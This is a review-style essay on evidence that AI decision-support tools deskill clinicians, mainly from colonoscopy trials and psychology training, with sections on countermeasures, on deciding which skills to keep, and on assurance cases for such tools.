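*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured how endoscopists performed after AI software was taken away. The trial ran at three Norwegian clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before the software was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. Seven were relatively inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

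The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before | With the software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The inexperienced doctors' figure of 36.3% was higher than at the start, but the difference nearly vanished once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for the patients and the doctors. Patients in the last phase were older, and the doctors who did most of the colonoscopies in that phase were mostly those who had found more polyps from the beginning.

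This does not contradict the Polish result, because the two studies measured performance under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their results show what happens on a day without the tool in a clinic that normally has it, which is what a hospital needs to know if it is worried about a software failure. The Norwegian results show how doctors perform after the tool has been removed, which is more relevant to a hospital thinking of ending its contract. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after removal, as expected under the attention account. That would also fit a change in habits that reverses quickly.

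Even as evidence about removal, the trial does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, although the target was at least 100. The trial also averaged results across the whole phase, so if doctors did badly for two weeks and then recovered, the average would barely change.

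The outcome measure is weaker too. Doctors judged each polyp's size by eye, comparing it with an instrument, and the trial did not confirm their findings with laboratory results. Leaving out polyps under 5 mm makes some sense because very small ones seldom become dangerous, but a doctor with worse search habits would be most likely to miss these. The two studies' results are closer than their headlines suggest, since the Polish doctors also found as many advanced adenomas as before.

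Two features of the trial could have concealed a loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary improvement could have offset some harm from the software. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have disliked it, and the sound it made annoyed some users. Doctors who ignored the software would have had no reason to search less carefully, so they are a poor test of how relying on it affects skill.

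The results for individual doctors add little. Pedersen and colleagues classify six of the 13 as having lost skill, five as having gained it and two as unchanged. But with about 100 colonoscopies per doctor in each phase, a doctor's result could easily rise or fall by six or seven points without any change in skill.

### Longer exposure

Doctors at Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital in Japan kept using detection software from January 2021 to December 2023, when half of the hospital's colonoscopy rooms had it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compares 2,356 patients from those rooms with 2,356 similar patients from rooms without the software. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. An earlier conference report of the same study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for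 Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), gives an adenoma detection rate of 40.5% with the software and 32.4% without it.

Unaided detection did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was introduced kept improving in the rooms without it, while the others stayed about the same. These doctors moved between aided and unaided work, as the Polish doctors did, so the two studies address the same question, with opposite results.

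This study also has weaknesses. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, and the study had no group who never used the software to show by how much. The researchers tracked performance with a running score that compares each doctor's results with set standards, so a very good doctor could decline somewhat and still score well. The study also took place at a single hospital and left out beginners. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the findings, notes that the research team included developers of the software, but still calls the study the first robust evidence against deskilling. "Robust" is generous, but the study does make a large and lasting decline at that hospital unlikely.

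Some researchers report that AI improves doctors' performance. In *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance Over Time With Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) studied software that helps doctors identify polyp types. They checked 2,855 diagnoses, made in Montreal between 2021 and 2025, against laboratory results. When doctors used the software, their odds of being right rose by 3.4% a month, or about 49% a year when compounded. Without it, their odds rose by 1.1% a month, or about 14% a year, an increase that could be due to chance.

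Oleksiw and colleagues take the faster rise with the software as a sign that doctors were learning from it. But there is only weak evidence that unaided judgements improved, as they should have if doctors had learned something they could use alone. The faster rise could come from better software, or from doctors learning when to believe it. At least 12 of the 30 doctors never used the software in the study, so the unaided judgements include those of doctors who had no chance to learn from it. The data show no sign of decline, which is somewhat reassuring.

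These colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about forgetting, which is what most people mean by deskilling, because the doctors in all of them did a good deal of unaided work or returned to it. Forgetting is more plausible in work where software prepares every case. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes the use of AI in planning radiation treatment, where staff said that their ability to make and check plans by hand had weakened. At a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of planners to produce a plan from scratch, which they saw as a vivid example of deskilling. Such a small, informal exercise cannot show how much skill anyone has lost, but a proper test would be worth running in this kind of work.

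### How often the tool has to be available

A fall in unaided skill does not automatically make a tool harmful. If the tool is available for a share *a* of cases, overall detection is:

overall = a × assisted + (1 − a) × unaided

Suppose that unaided detection falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in Poland, and that detection with the tool is a hypothetical 35%. The clinic breaks even when the overall rate returns to 28.4%:

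a × 35 + (1 − a) × 22.4 = 28.4, so a = 6.0 / 12.6 ≈ 0.48

The break-even share is the loss without the tool divided by the sum of that loss and the gain with the tool, both measured from the original rate. Here the loss is 6.0 points and the gain is 6.6, so the tool must be available in about 48% of cases to break even.

| Share of cases with the tool | Overall detection if the tool gives 35% | Overall detection at the Polish 25.3% |
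|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| 25% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| 48% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| 75% | 31.9% | 24.6% |
| 100% | 35.0% | 25.3% |

If detection in the Polish centres would have stayed at 28.4% without the tool, the tool does not break even at any share of colonoscopies, because detection with it was lower than before it arrived. That assumption is doubtful if the patients had changed. If doctors who had never used the tool would have found adenomas in 24% of the later patients, the tool would break even when used in about 55% of colonoscopies.

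The gain from the tool is also in dispute. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which detection was 44.7% with software and 36.7% without. If using the tool lowered doctors' unaided detection rate by six points, a clinic starting at 36.7% would need to use it for 43% of patients to keep its overall rate unchanged. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials like these overestimate the gain, because doctors who use AI for some patients in a trial may become worse at working without it for the others. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had also been using AI. At Stanford, where she works, a three-month test found detection rates of 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it. In a clinic with similar results, any loss of unaided skill would leave patients worse off overall.

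The formula treats unaided performance as fixed, but it may depend on how often the tool is available. Suppose the tool is available for 95% of patients, and doctors become so unused to working alone that their unaided detection rate drops to 15%. If their rate with the tool is 35%, the overall rate would still be 34%, well above the original 28.4%. A manager who watched only the overall rate would think the tool was a success, yet a patient examined while the software was down would be only about half as likely to have an adenoma found as before the clinic bought it. The harm would be greater if the software tended to fail in difficult cases, where an unaided doctor most needs her skill.

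### What the reviews conclude

Reviews of deskilling find much more concern than measurement. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, searched for medical papers that dealt substantially with the subject and found 22. Six reported interviews about people's attitudes and experiences, and the rest were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. None tested what clinicians could do without AI after a period of using it. The papers differed on whether over-reliance leads to deskilling or the reverse. Both could be true, but finding out requires studies that follow the same clinicians over time, and Natali and colleagues call for more of them.

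A year later, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and graded it a "signal", meaning a result from a single study or from designs whose results other factors could distort. The Norwegian and Japanese results, which had been published by then, weaken that signal.

Margondai and colleagues also call the Polish result a contested first signal, and compare it with evidence on earlier technologies. Two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Another, of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. These findings are weak reassurance for clinicians, because the pupils were still being taught mathematics, and older people whose minds are in good condition may be more likely to use technology. By contrast, people who habitually navigate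 by GPS have worse spatial memory, and theirs declined more steeply over three years.

Other writers treat loss of skill as nearly settled. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* argues that psychologists could lose diagnostic skill, and relies largely on the Polish result, which it describes as a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy. The Polish study measured how often doctors found a growth, which is different from diagnostic accuracy, and that rate fell by six percentage points, or about 21% of its original value. The argument may be correct, but nobody has measured the effect in psychologists. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news report for *Nature*, cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey did not measure skill, but such widespread worry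 is a good reason to run better studies.

### A study that could settle it

A decisive study would randomly assign doctors, and not just patients or days, to work with or without the tool. Both groups would then face the same changes in workload, patients and national policy, so these could not explain a difference between them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports a four-week study in which people judged claims with an AI's help. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI fell from week to week, but no group worked without AI, so the researchers could not tell whether the AI caused the decline.

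Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without the tool, in random order. This design needs fewer doctors because each serves as their own comparison. But it works poorly if the harm lasts, since doctors who lost skill while using the tool first would still be affected when they worked without it, making the unaided results look worse than they should. Assigning doctors to two separate groups, one with the tool and one without, would avoid this problem.

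The researchers would test unaided performance at least four times: before doctors get the tool, on days without it during regular use, in the first weeks after its removal, and some months later. They would count laboratory-confirmed adenomas of every size, as well as sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that are easy to miss and that the Polish study left out of its detection rate. They would also record withdrawal times. Eye tracking could show whether doctors who missed a polyp had looked at it.

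Such a trial would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group at each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and about 3,400 to detect a fall half that size. Because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, the real numbers would be higher, and the trial would need dozens of doctors rather than 13 or 19. Some of the doctors with the tool should use it for almost every patient for a year or more, because a trial in which everyone keeps practising unaided would again show little about forgetting.

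## Training, psychologists' skills, and which skills to keep

A trial of skill loss has to test people before they get the tool, which is impossible for trainees who have had it since their first placement. If a newly qualified psychologist cannot assess suicide risk without software, she probably either never formed the skill (never-skilling) or learned the tool's mistakes as if they were sound practice (mis-skilling). These problems need different remedies from skill loss. Practice should restore a lost skill, usually in less time than it took to learn. A psychologist who never had the skill must learn it from the beginning, perhaps while carrying a full caseload. One who learned it wrongly needs someone to correct her, because practising alone would strengthen the wrong habit.

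*AI In Dental Education* gives the example of students who absorb an AI tool's biased associations between race or gender and a diagnosis, then repeat them in their own reasoning. Greengrass points out that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career, and that expertise is uneven. A psychologist who has treated anxiety for twenty years may be close to a beginner at treating psychosis. If software formulates her first psychosis cases, she too could fail to learn how to formulate them.

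Experienced clinicians may notice a decline in their skills because they remember finding the work easier. A trainee has no such memory, and her work with the tool looks sound to both her and her supervisor. In *Never-Skilling*, Oakley (2026) makes this point about young doctors, who can look competent until the AI is unavailable. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, provides some support. People did better with AI than they did afterwards without it. Those who had asked for help then solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

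### Experiments outside medicine

In the best-known experiment on skill formation, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to complete two short tasks using a code library they had never used before. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance.

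The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Engineers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them themselves. This is the most worrying result for clinicians, because services expect them to find errors in a tool's advice.

The engineers' quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. The four who had it write the code averaged 39%, and the four who kept asking it to fix or check their work averaged 24%. Seven others, who asked only about concepts and resolved their own errors, averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. But these groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been the ones who chose to ask about concepts.

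The AI group also rated its own learning lower, so learners may sense that they have learned less without knowing what they are missing. A trainee in that position could not tell her supervisor which patients she is not ready to see.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip without penalty.

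| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could pass that test with AI, so most of those excluded came from the group without AI. The second experiment corrected this by testing people before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to six points. The difference in skipping in that experiment could be due to chance.

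Participants had also used AI for only about ten minutes, and nobody tested them again. They earned the same whether or not they persisted, whereas a trainee psychologist has a qualification at stake and a client in front of her. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether people fail to form a skill over years of training.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested participants' recall of their own code immediately after a session and again later. In the immediate test, 85% of the 26 participants who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line, compared with 48% of the 29 who had used it. In the later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the unaided group. Some of the difference may reflect time spent, since the unaided group worked for nearly twice as long on one task.

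AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying scored higher on a later test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which reviews such experiments, reports the gain as 0.27 standard deviations among 211 participants, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Students who asked the AI to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. The students' ratings of their own knowledge did not rise with their scores, which is another reason not to rely on learners' own reports of their progress.

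These results are compatible if AI assistants help people learn by explaining a task but hinder learning by doing it for them. Most of the evidence comes from people who chose how to use the AI. One exception, cited by Liu and colleagues, is a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues. High-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor partly prevented this. A psychology course could likewise give trainees a tool that generates questions about their formulation instead of writing it for them.

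### Medical and psychology trainees

There is hardly any direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees. Turney, Young and Chauhan reviewed research on AI and medical students' clinical reasoning and were struck by how few studies they found. *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use*, a review by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios. But this does not show that AI weakened their training, because students who had never used it might have missed the same errors.

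Most studies of medical students test AI as a teacher, with encouraging but weak results. *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* describes a pilot in which 44 students prepared cases with and without a chatbot built around their course. Teachers rated the students' written preparation and group discussion higher when the students had used the chatbot, but a delayed knowledge test showed no clear difference. In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Peer Teaching in Orthopedic Clinical Education*, students taught with AI did better on knowledge, a practical examination and clinical reasoning. However, students were not assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

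The most useful study for psychologists is a randomised experiment with 94 novice counsellors. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) had each counsellor hold text conversations with simulated patients before, during and after a practice session. Half also received comments from the software on their practice replies. A comment might point out a missed chance to show empathy, explain why it mattered and suggest better wording.

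Counsellors who received feedback got better at reflecting back what the patient had said and at asking questions. The share of their replies that did this well rose by about four percentage points for reflecting and seven for questions. The share of replies that showed empathy well rose by five points in the feedback group and fell by ten among counsellors who practised without feedback. The five-point rise could be chance, but the difference between the groups is unlikely to be.

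Louie and colleagues suggest that the second group learned the wrong habits from the simulated patients' reactions. The patients reacted sceptically to premature advice, so counsellors gave less of it. But the patients responded no differently to empathetic replies than to others, so counsellors had no reason to keep making the effort to empathise. If this explanation is right, the researchers observed mis-skilling as it happened. The group that practised without feedback also became more confident in its listening skills. On average, these counsellors went from ranking themselves about 12 percentile points too low to about six points too high.

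The whole session lasted 75 minutes, and the final conversation was with another simulated patient, so nobody knows whether real clients would notice a difference. Software also scored the conversations, and it matched expert judgements of empathy about 81% of the time, roughly as often as the experts agreed with each other. The study did not compare the feedback with a human supervisor's.

A second randomised study found no clear advantage for simulated patients. In *The effect of AI-enabled virtual patient simulation on training outcomes*, Cecil, Kokje and colleagues (2026) assigned 87 psychology students and psychotherapy trainees in Germany and the UK to either four spoken consultations with virtual patients, with automated feedback, or four role-play videos on YouTube. Both groups felt more competent and less insecure afterwards, with no clear difference between them. A study of this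 size could have detected only a moderate to large difference. The main outcomes were also participants' own ratings, and Louie and colleagues' results show that a trainee's confidence can rise while her empathy falls.

### The psychologist's skills at stake

Decision-support tools can take over part of at least four skills: interviewing, case formulation, risk assessment and noticing what a patient leaves out. Nobody has measured whether psychologists who use such tools lose any of these skills, or whether trainees fail to develop them.

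| Skill | What a tool can replace | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | A chatbot asks the first questions and the clinician receives a report | Novice counsellors' changes over one session with simulated patients |
| Case formulation | A language model writes the first draft | None on unaided skill |
| Risk assessment | A score or risk level arrives before the conversation about risk | Experiments on whether advice biases the judgement, with no later unaided test |
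| Noticing omissions | A summary selects what the clinician reads | Clinicians added fewer labels of their own to notes that software had already labelled |

Interviewing may be the skill that the others depend on most. A therapist who starts from a chatbot's report already has a list of problems to confirm, and a trainee who always starts there may get little practice at deciding what to ask next. But the report may also leave the trainee more time for the questions that matter, which could make her a better interviewer.

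Trainees learn formulation largely by proposing an explanation, finding that it does not fit the client, and revising it with a supervisor. Editing a fluent draft gives them less practice at proposing explanations. In risk assessment, the main danger is that trainees learn to ask only about the factors in the score and miss other warning signs, such as a client with a low score having given away his dog last week.

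The things a client leaves out are the hardest to learn about from text. If a client answers every question about her marriage by talking about her job, an experienced psychologist notices, but a summary will most likely include what she said about her job without mentioning that she didn't discuss her marriage.

A university could measure all of this without waiting for patient outcomes. Trainees could watch the same recorded interview and each write a formulation alone. Supervisors could then rate the formulations without knowing who had trained with AI. Actors could also play clients who are hiding something, such as violence at home, and researchers could count how many trainees uncover it. Software can already do part of the scoring. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training*, physicians in a mental health class in Tübingen, Germany,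 interviewed simulated patients, and the system assessed how complete a history they had taken. That study tested only whether the method was practical and acceptable.

### Countermeasures

The most common proposal is regular practice without AI. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, want hospitals to schedule sessions without any digital aids, where trainees are allowed to work slowly. Levartovsky and Kopylov ask for the same in endoscopy training, and van de Sande and colleagues extend the proposal to qualified doctors, both in letters about the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. A psychologist could do one assessment a fortnight from the referral letter and her own interview, then discuss it with her supervisor before opening the AI tool.

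Such sessions need enforcing. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, some participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway: about 35% in the first, and about 25% in the second, even after a warning. Trainees with a deadline and ChatGPT on their phones may do the same.

Writing down a judgement before seeing the advice is better for patients than working without the tool, because they still benefit from it. Researchers have tested how this order affects accuracy, with mixed results, but not whether it maintains a skill. It probably helps only if the trainee makes a real attempt. A supervisor who occasionally reads the first judgements would soon notice a trainee who enters the same diagnosis every time.

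Periodically testing clinicians without AI would at least reveal a decline in skill. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) note that people in medicine are far more willing to test algorithms than qualified doctors. One exception is Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade the images. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, because a combined figure can hide a decline. Ong and colleagues also suggest unannounced breaks from AI. In a clinic, these would withhold a useful tool from patients, so it is better to start with simulated cases.

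Psychology training already includes supervision, but supervisors may need to change what they look at. A good report is weak evidence of a trainee's skill if software drafted it, so supervisors would have to watch recordings of interviews or ask trainees to defend their reasoning without notes. El Tarhouny and Farghaly add that trainees often know more about the technology than their teachers.

Levartovsky and Kopylov wrote in December 2025 that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy was developing guidelines for training alongside AI, but that the evidence for them was scarce. Their own suggestions include formal tests of competence and separate teaching on the flat growths that software often misses.

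Aviation has the most developed system of recurrent training. The European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, and airlines encourage them to fly manually when the weather is good and the workload is low, according to Ong and colleagues. They propose clinical simulations in which the AI fails, so that clinicians can practise recognising the failure and taking over. The long fall in airline deaths makes aviation's approach attractive, although better aircraft and accident investigation also contributed to the fall. Pilots can still rely too much on automation despite this training. In 2013 the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 relied on an automatic throttle that they had set up wrongly, did not notice the aircraft slowing, and crashed at San Francisco.

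Yuichi Mori, a researcher on the Polish study, told Lenharo that no remedy for deskilling has been established yet. The remedies with experimental support are feedback on simulated practice and software designed as a tutor. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that prompting people to reflect on their own thinking led them to delegate less to a language model. Nobody has followed clinicians for long enough to see whether any of these methods preserves their ability to work without AI.

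There is also disagreement about when trainees should first get AI. Ong and colleagues suggest restricting access until trainees have reached basic competence. That would guarantee some unaided practice, but beginners often learn faster with guidance, which becomes redundant as they improve. Greengrass discusses this pattern, known as the expertise reversal effect. A complete ban could therefore slow trainees down without making them more skilled. A better fit for both concerns is to allow, from the start, tools that explain or give feedback, and to delay tools that make the judgement for trainees.

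### Whether lost skill matters when the tool is better

Medicine has abandoned many skills with no obvious harm. Physicians no longer taste urine to detect sugar, and laboratory machines do most blood cell counts. Psychologists used to score long personality questionnaires by hand, but software now does it faster and with fewer errors. The physician Samir Grover argues that some never-skilling is almost certain, because insisting on manual work is inefficient when a safe, regulated automated alternative exists. He wants educators to decide which skills to let go, which to keep at a baseline for safety, and which new ones clinicians need for overseeing AI.

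Practising something a machine does better also takes up time that a trainee could spend with clients. And a clinician who keeps her own judgement may use it to overrule a tool that is right, as psychologists did with Meehl's formulas.

Opponents reply that tools break down. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. An outage would usually be more serious for a psychologist than for an accountant, because assessing a suicidal teenager cannot wait until the software is working again.

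They also point to unusual cases and to the need to check the tool. A tool trained mostly on common problems may do badly with a recently arrived refugee whose distress takes an unfamiliar form, and the clinician has to recognise that the case is unusual. Laboratories have the same problem, and their staff still examine some abnormal blood samples under a microscope. Only some laboratory staff therefore need to do this well. A mental health service could likewise rely on a few specialists for some skills, if other staff know when to call them.

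The examples of harmless skill loss mostly involve measurements that someone can verify independently. A laboratory can check its machine with a sample of known sugar content, so nobody needs to be able to judge sugar by taste. There is no equivalent sample for checking a case formulation. Psychologists who can no longer write a good formulation will struggle to recognise when one is bad, and so will the people who are supposed to evaluate the tool.

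### Deciding which skills to keep

A service can estimate what a skill is worth by counting the cases in which it would change the result:

value of the skill = better decisions without the tool + extra tool errors caught − extra correct advice overruled

A hypothetical psychologist ranks 1,000 referrals a year with a tool that is right 95% of the time but unavailable for 20 of them. In those 20 cases, she would be right 80% of the time if she had kept her skill and 60% if she had lost it, a difference of four cases. In the other 980, the tool would make 49 errors. She would correct 40% of them with her skill and 10% without it, a difference of about 15. But with her skill she would also overrule 2% of the tool's correct advice instead of 1%, which adds about nine errors. Keeping her skill therefore adds about ten correct decisions a year.

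If she kept the skill by ranking 100 real referrals without the tool, she would get about 15 more of them wrong than with it. That practice would do more harm than the skill prevents. She could avoid the extra errors by practising on old cases, or by recording her own ranking before looking at the tool's.

The balance also changes as tools improve. If the tool were right 99% of the time and nothing else changed, she would catch about three more errors with her skill but overrule about ten more correct recommendations. Even with the four cases gained when the tool is down, the skill would do slightly more harm than good unless she learned to overrule the tool less often. However, this calculation counts every error equally, and a service most concerned to avoid missing a suicidal child should give that error far more weight, which could reverse the result.

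These numbers are unknown for most of a psychologist's work. Until someone measures them, a service can ask how it would find the tool's errors if its staff lost the skill, and how soon staff would need the skill if the tool failed.

| Skill | How would errors come to light without it? | How soon would staff need it? | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring questionnaires by hand | A second program or a recount | Within days | Let it go |
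| Ranking routine referrals | Some at the first appointment, perhaps too late | Within a day or so | Every clinician keeps a baseline, with regular unaided tests |
| Assessing suicide risk in conversation | Often only after harm | At once | Every clinician keeps it in full |
| Case formulation | Mainly through another clinician who has the skill, or the client's objections | Within days or weeks | Trainees learn it before using drafts, and clinicians keep practising |
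| Noticing omissions | Perhaps never | During the interview | Every clinician keeps it in full |

Trainees need a further check, because they may have to learn one skill before they can acquire another. Liu and colleagues make this point about fractions, which a calculator can handle but which pupils need for algebra. Scoring a few questionnaires by hand might similarly teach a trainee what a score leaves out, even if she never does it after qualifying.

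## How an assurance case for a decision-support tool is built

A service that wants its psychologists to remain able to rank referrals unaided will eventually have to convince others that they can, and that they work safely when they use the tool. It can do this with an assurance case, which engineers call a safety case when the goal is safety. Each case covers only one setting, so the same software may need a new case when a second hospital buys it.

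British industries mostly adopted safety cases after disasters, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The nuclear industry came first, in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after the Piper Alpha explosion and the King's Cross and Clapham accidents of the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses how to meet it and argues that it has done so. Detailed rules, by contrast, can fall behind a technology that changes quickly.

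The method has also been applied to hospitals. In *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services*, Despotou, Ryan and colleagues (2017) drew up a skeleton case for an emergency department that depends on several computer systems. They asked what would happen if each step of the work went wrong in one of several standard ways, such as being left out. They listed three safeguards against wrong prescriptions: guidance for the prescriber, an electronic alert, and a review by another clinician. The table uses that hazard to show the parts of a case, with invented wording and figures.

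| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | States what the whole argument has to establish | Wrong prescriptions very rarely harm patients in this department |
| Context | Fixes the setting in which the goal has to hold | An emergency department with electronic prescribing and a second clinician on every shift |
| Strategy | Explains how the goal breaks down into smaller claims | Take each way a prescription can go wrong and deal with it separately |
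| Claim | Makes a statement that someone could show to be false | The alert catches at least 90% of dangerous doses |
| Evidence | Gives a reason to believe the claim | The results of entering 200 dangerous doses in a test system |
| Assumption | Records what the argument relies on without proving it | The second clinician checks the dose even when no alert appears |

The assumptions in an assurance case often matter most. Suppose the guidance prevents 90% of dangerous prescriptions, the alert catches 90% of the rest, and the second clinician catches 90% of those that the alert misses. One in 1,000 then gets through. If the second clinician takes the absence of an alert to mean that the dose is safe, one in 100 gets through.

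Engineers often draw a case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a system of boxes and arrows that the University of York developed in the 1990s. A diagram makes a missing step easier to see. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a case for a general-purpose AI model that put evidence directly under the claim that the model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting them. A report on a referral tool's accuracy, placed directly under "this tool is safe here", would leave the same gap. The reader would not learn whether the test patients resembled the service's own patients, or what psychologists do with the tool's rankings.

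### The Turing method for mental healthcare

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has adapted the method to ethical goals. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) set out the general idea, and *Trustworthy Assurance of Digital Mental Healthcare* (Burr and Powell, 2022) applied it to mental health. A team starts with a goal such as fairness or explainability, breaks it down into claims about the product or how the team built it, and attaches evidence to each claim.

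The difficult step is choosing claims that together establish the goal. In one of Burr and Powell's examples, the goal is that an app respects users' privacy, and the supporting claim is that it collects no personal data. This is not enough, because an app that collects no personal data could still disturb people with notifications all day. In another example, the developers of a therapy chatbot claim that it is an accessible alternative to a human therapist. Their evidence is that most users in a test found its avatar "friendly and realistic", which could be true even if the claim were false.

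Burr and Powell offer two templates, which they call argument patterns, to help teams find suitable claims. The fairness pattern has four branches, which require the team to show that it has dealt with bias, that the product does not exclude people, that the product does not discriminate, and that its benefits reach the worst-off people. One claim under the second branch is that patients can still use a non-digital service. The explainability pattern covers how the team made its decisions as well as how the model behaves. It includes a claim that the system is unlikely to harm users' informed judgement in the long term, which for a clinician comes close to a claim about deskilling. The pattern does not specify how to test that claim.

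The Alan Turing Institute's *Co-Designing Trustworthy Assurance* describes the workshops that informed the patterns. Developers, researchers, policy-makers and regulators attended two sessions together. People who had used digital mental health tools met separately, with support from the McPin Foundation, a mental health research charity. Every group cared about fairness but understood it differently. The users talked about exclusion, historical discrimination and the loss of face-to-face care, and many were distrustful. One asked whether psychiatrists might promote a technology because it made their own lives easier. Another had accepted online therapy only because the waiting list for counselling was two years long, which suggests that a patient's agreement to use a tool is weak evidence that the patient chose it freely.

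In the second professional workshop, participants tried to build assurance cases for a hypothetical tool that advises a psychiatrist during a consultation. One group worked on fair outcomes for patients. The other worked on protecting the psychiatrist's professional judgement, because its members worried about automation bias, long-term effects on skill, and junior psychiatrists who might not dare to contradict the software. They proposed support from a senior mentor and positive self-evaluation by the psychiatrist as evidence that the service had managed these risks.

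Self-evaluation is poor evidence for that claim, because physicians can underestimate a tool's influence on them and novice counsellors can grow more confident as their empathy declines. The group identified the right risk but needed to test what psychiatrists do when the tool is wrong.

Neither group finished its case. They lacked time, the method was unfamiliar, and regulators and developers found it hard to agree on a shared goal. Still, 13 of the 15 people who answered a survey afterwards thought the method would help to identify ethical risks, and the other two were undecided. Participants also had practical objections. A policy-maker had seen many equality assessments that were little more than box-ticking, and a developer thought that such open-ended cases would make manufacturers hard to compare. Another developer said that how a customer uses the software after buying it "can be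 a bit of a mystery". A developer in that position cannot write a convincing case alone, because the customer has much of the evidence.

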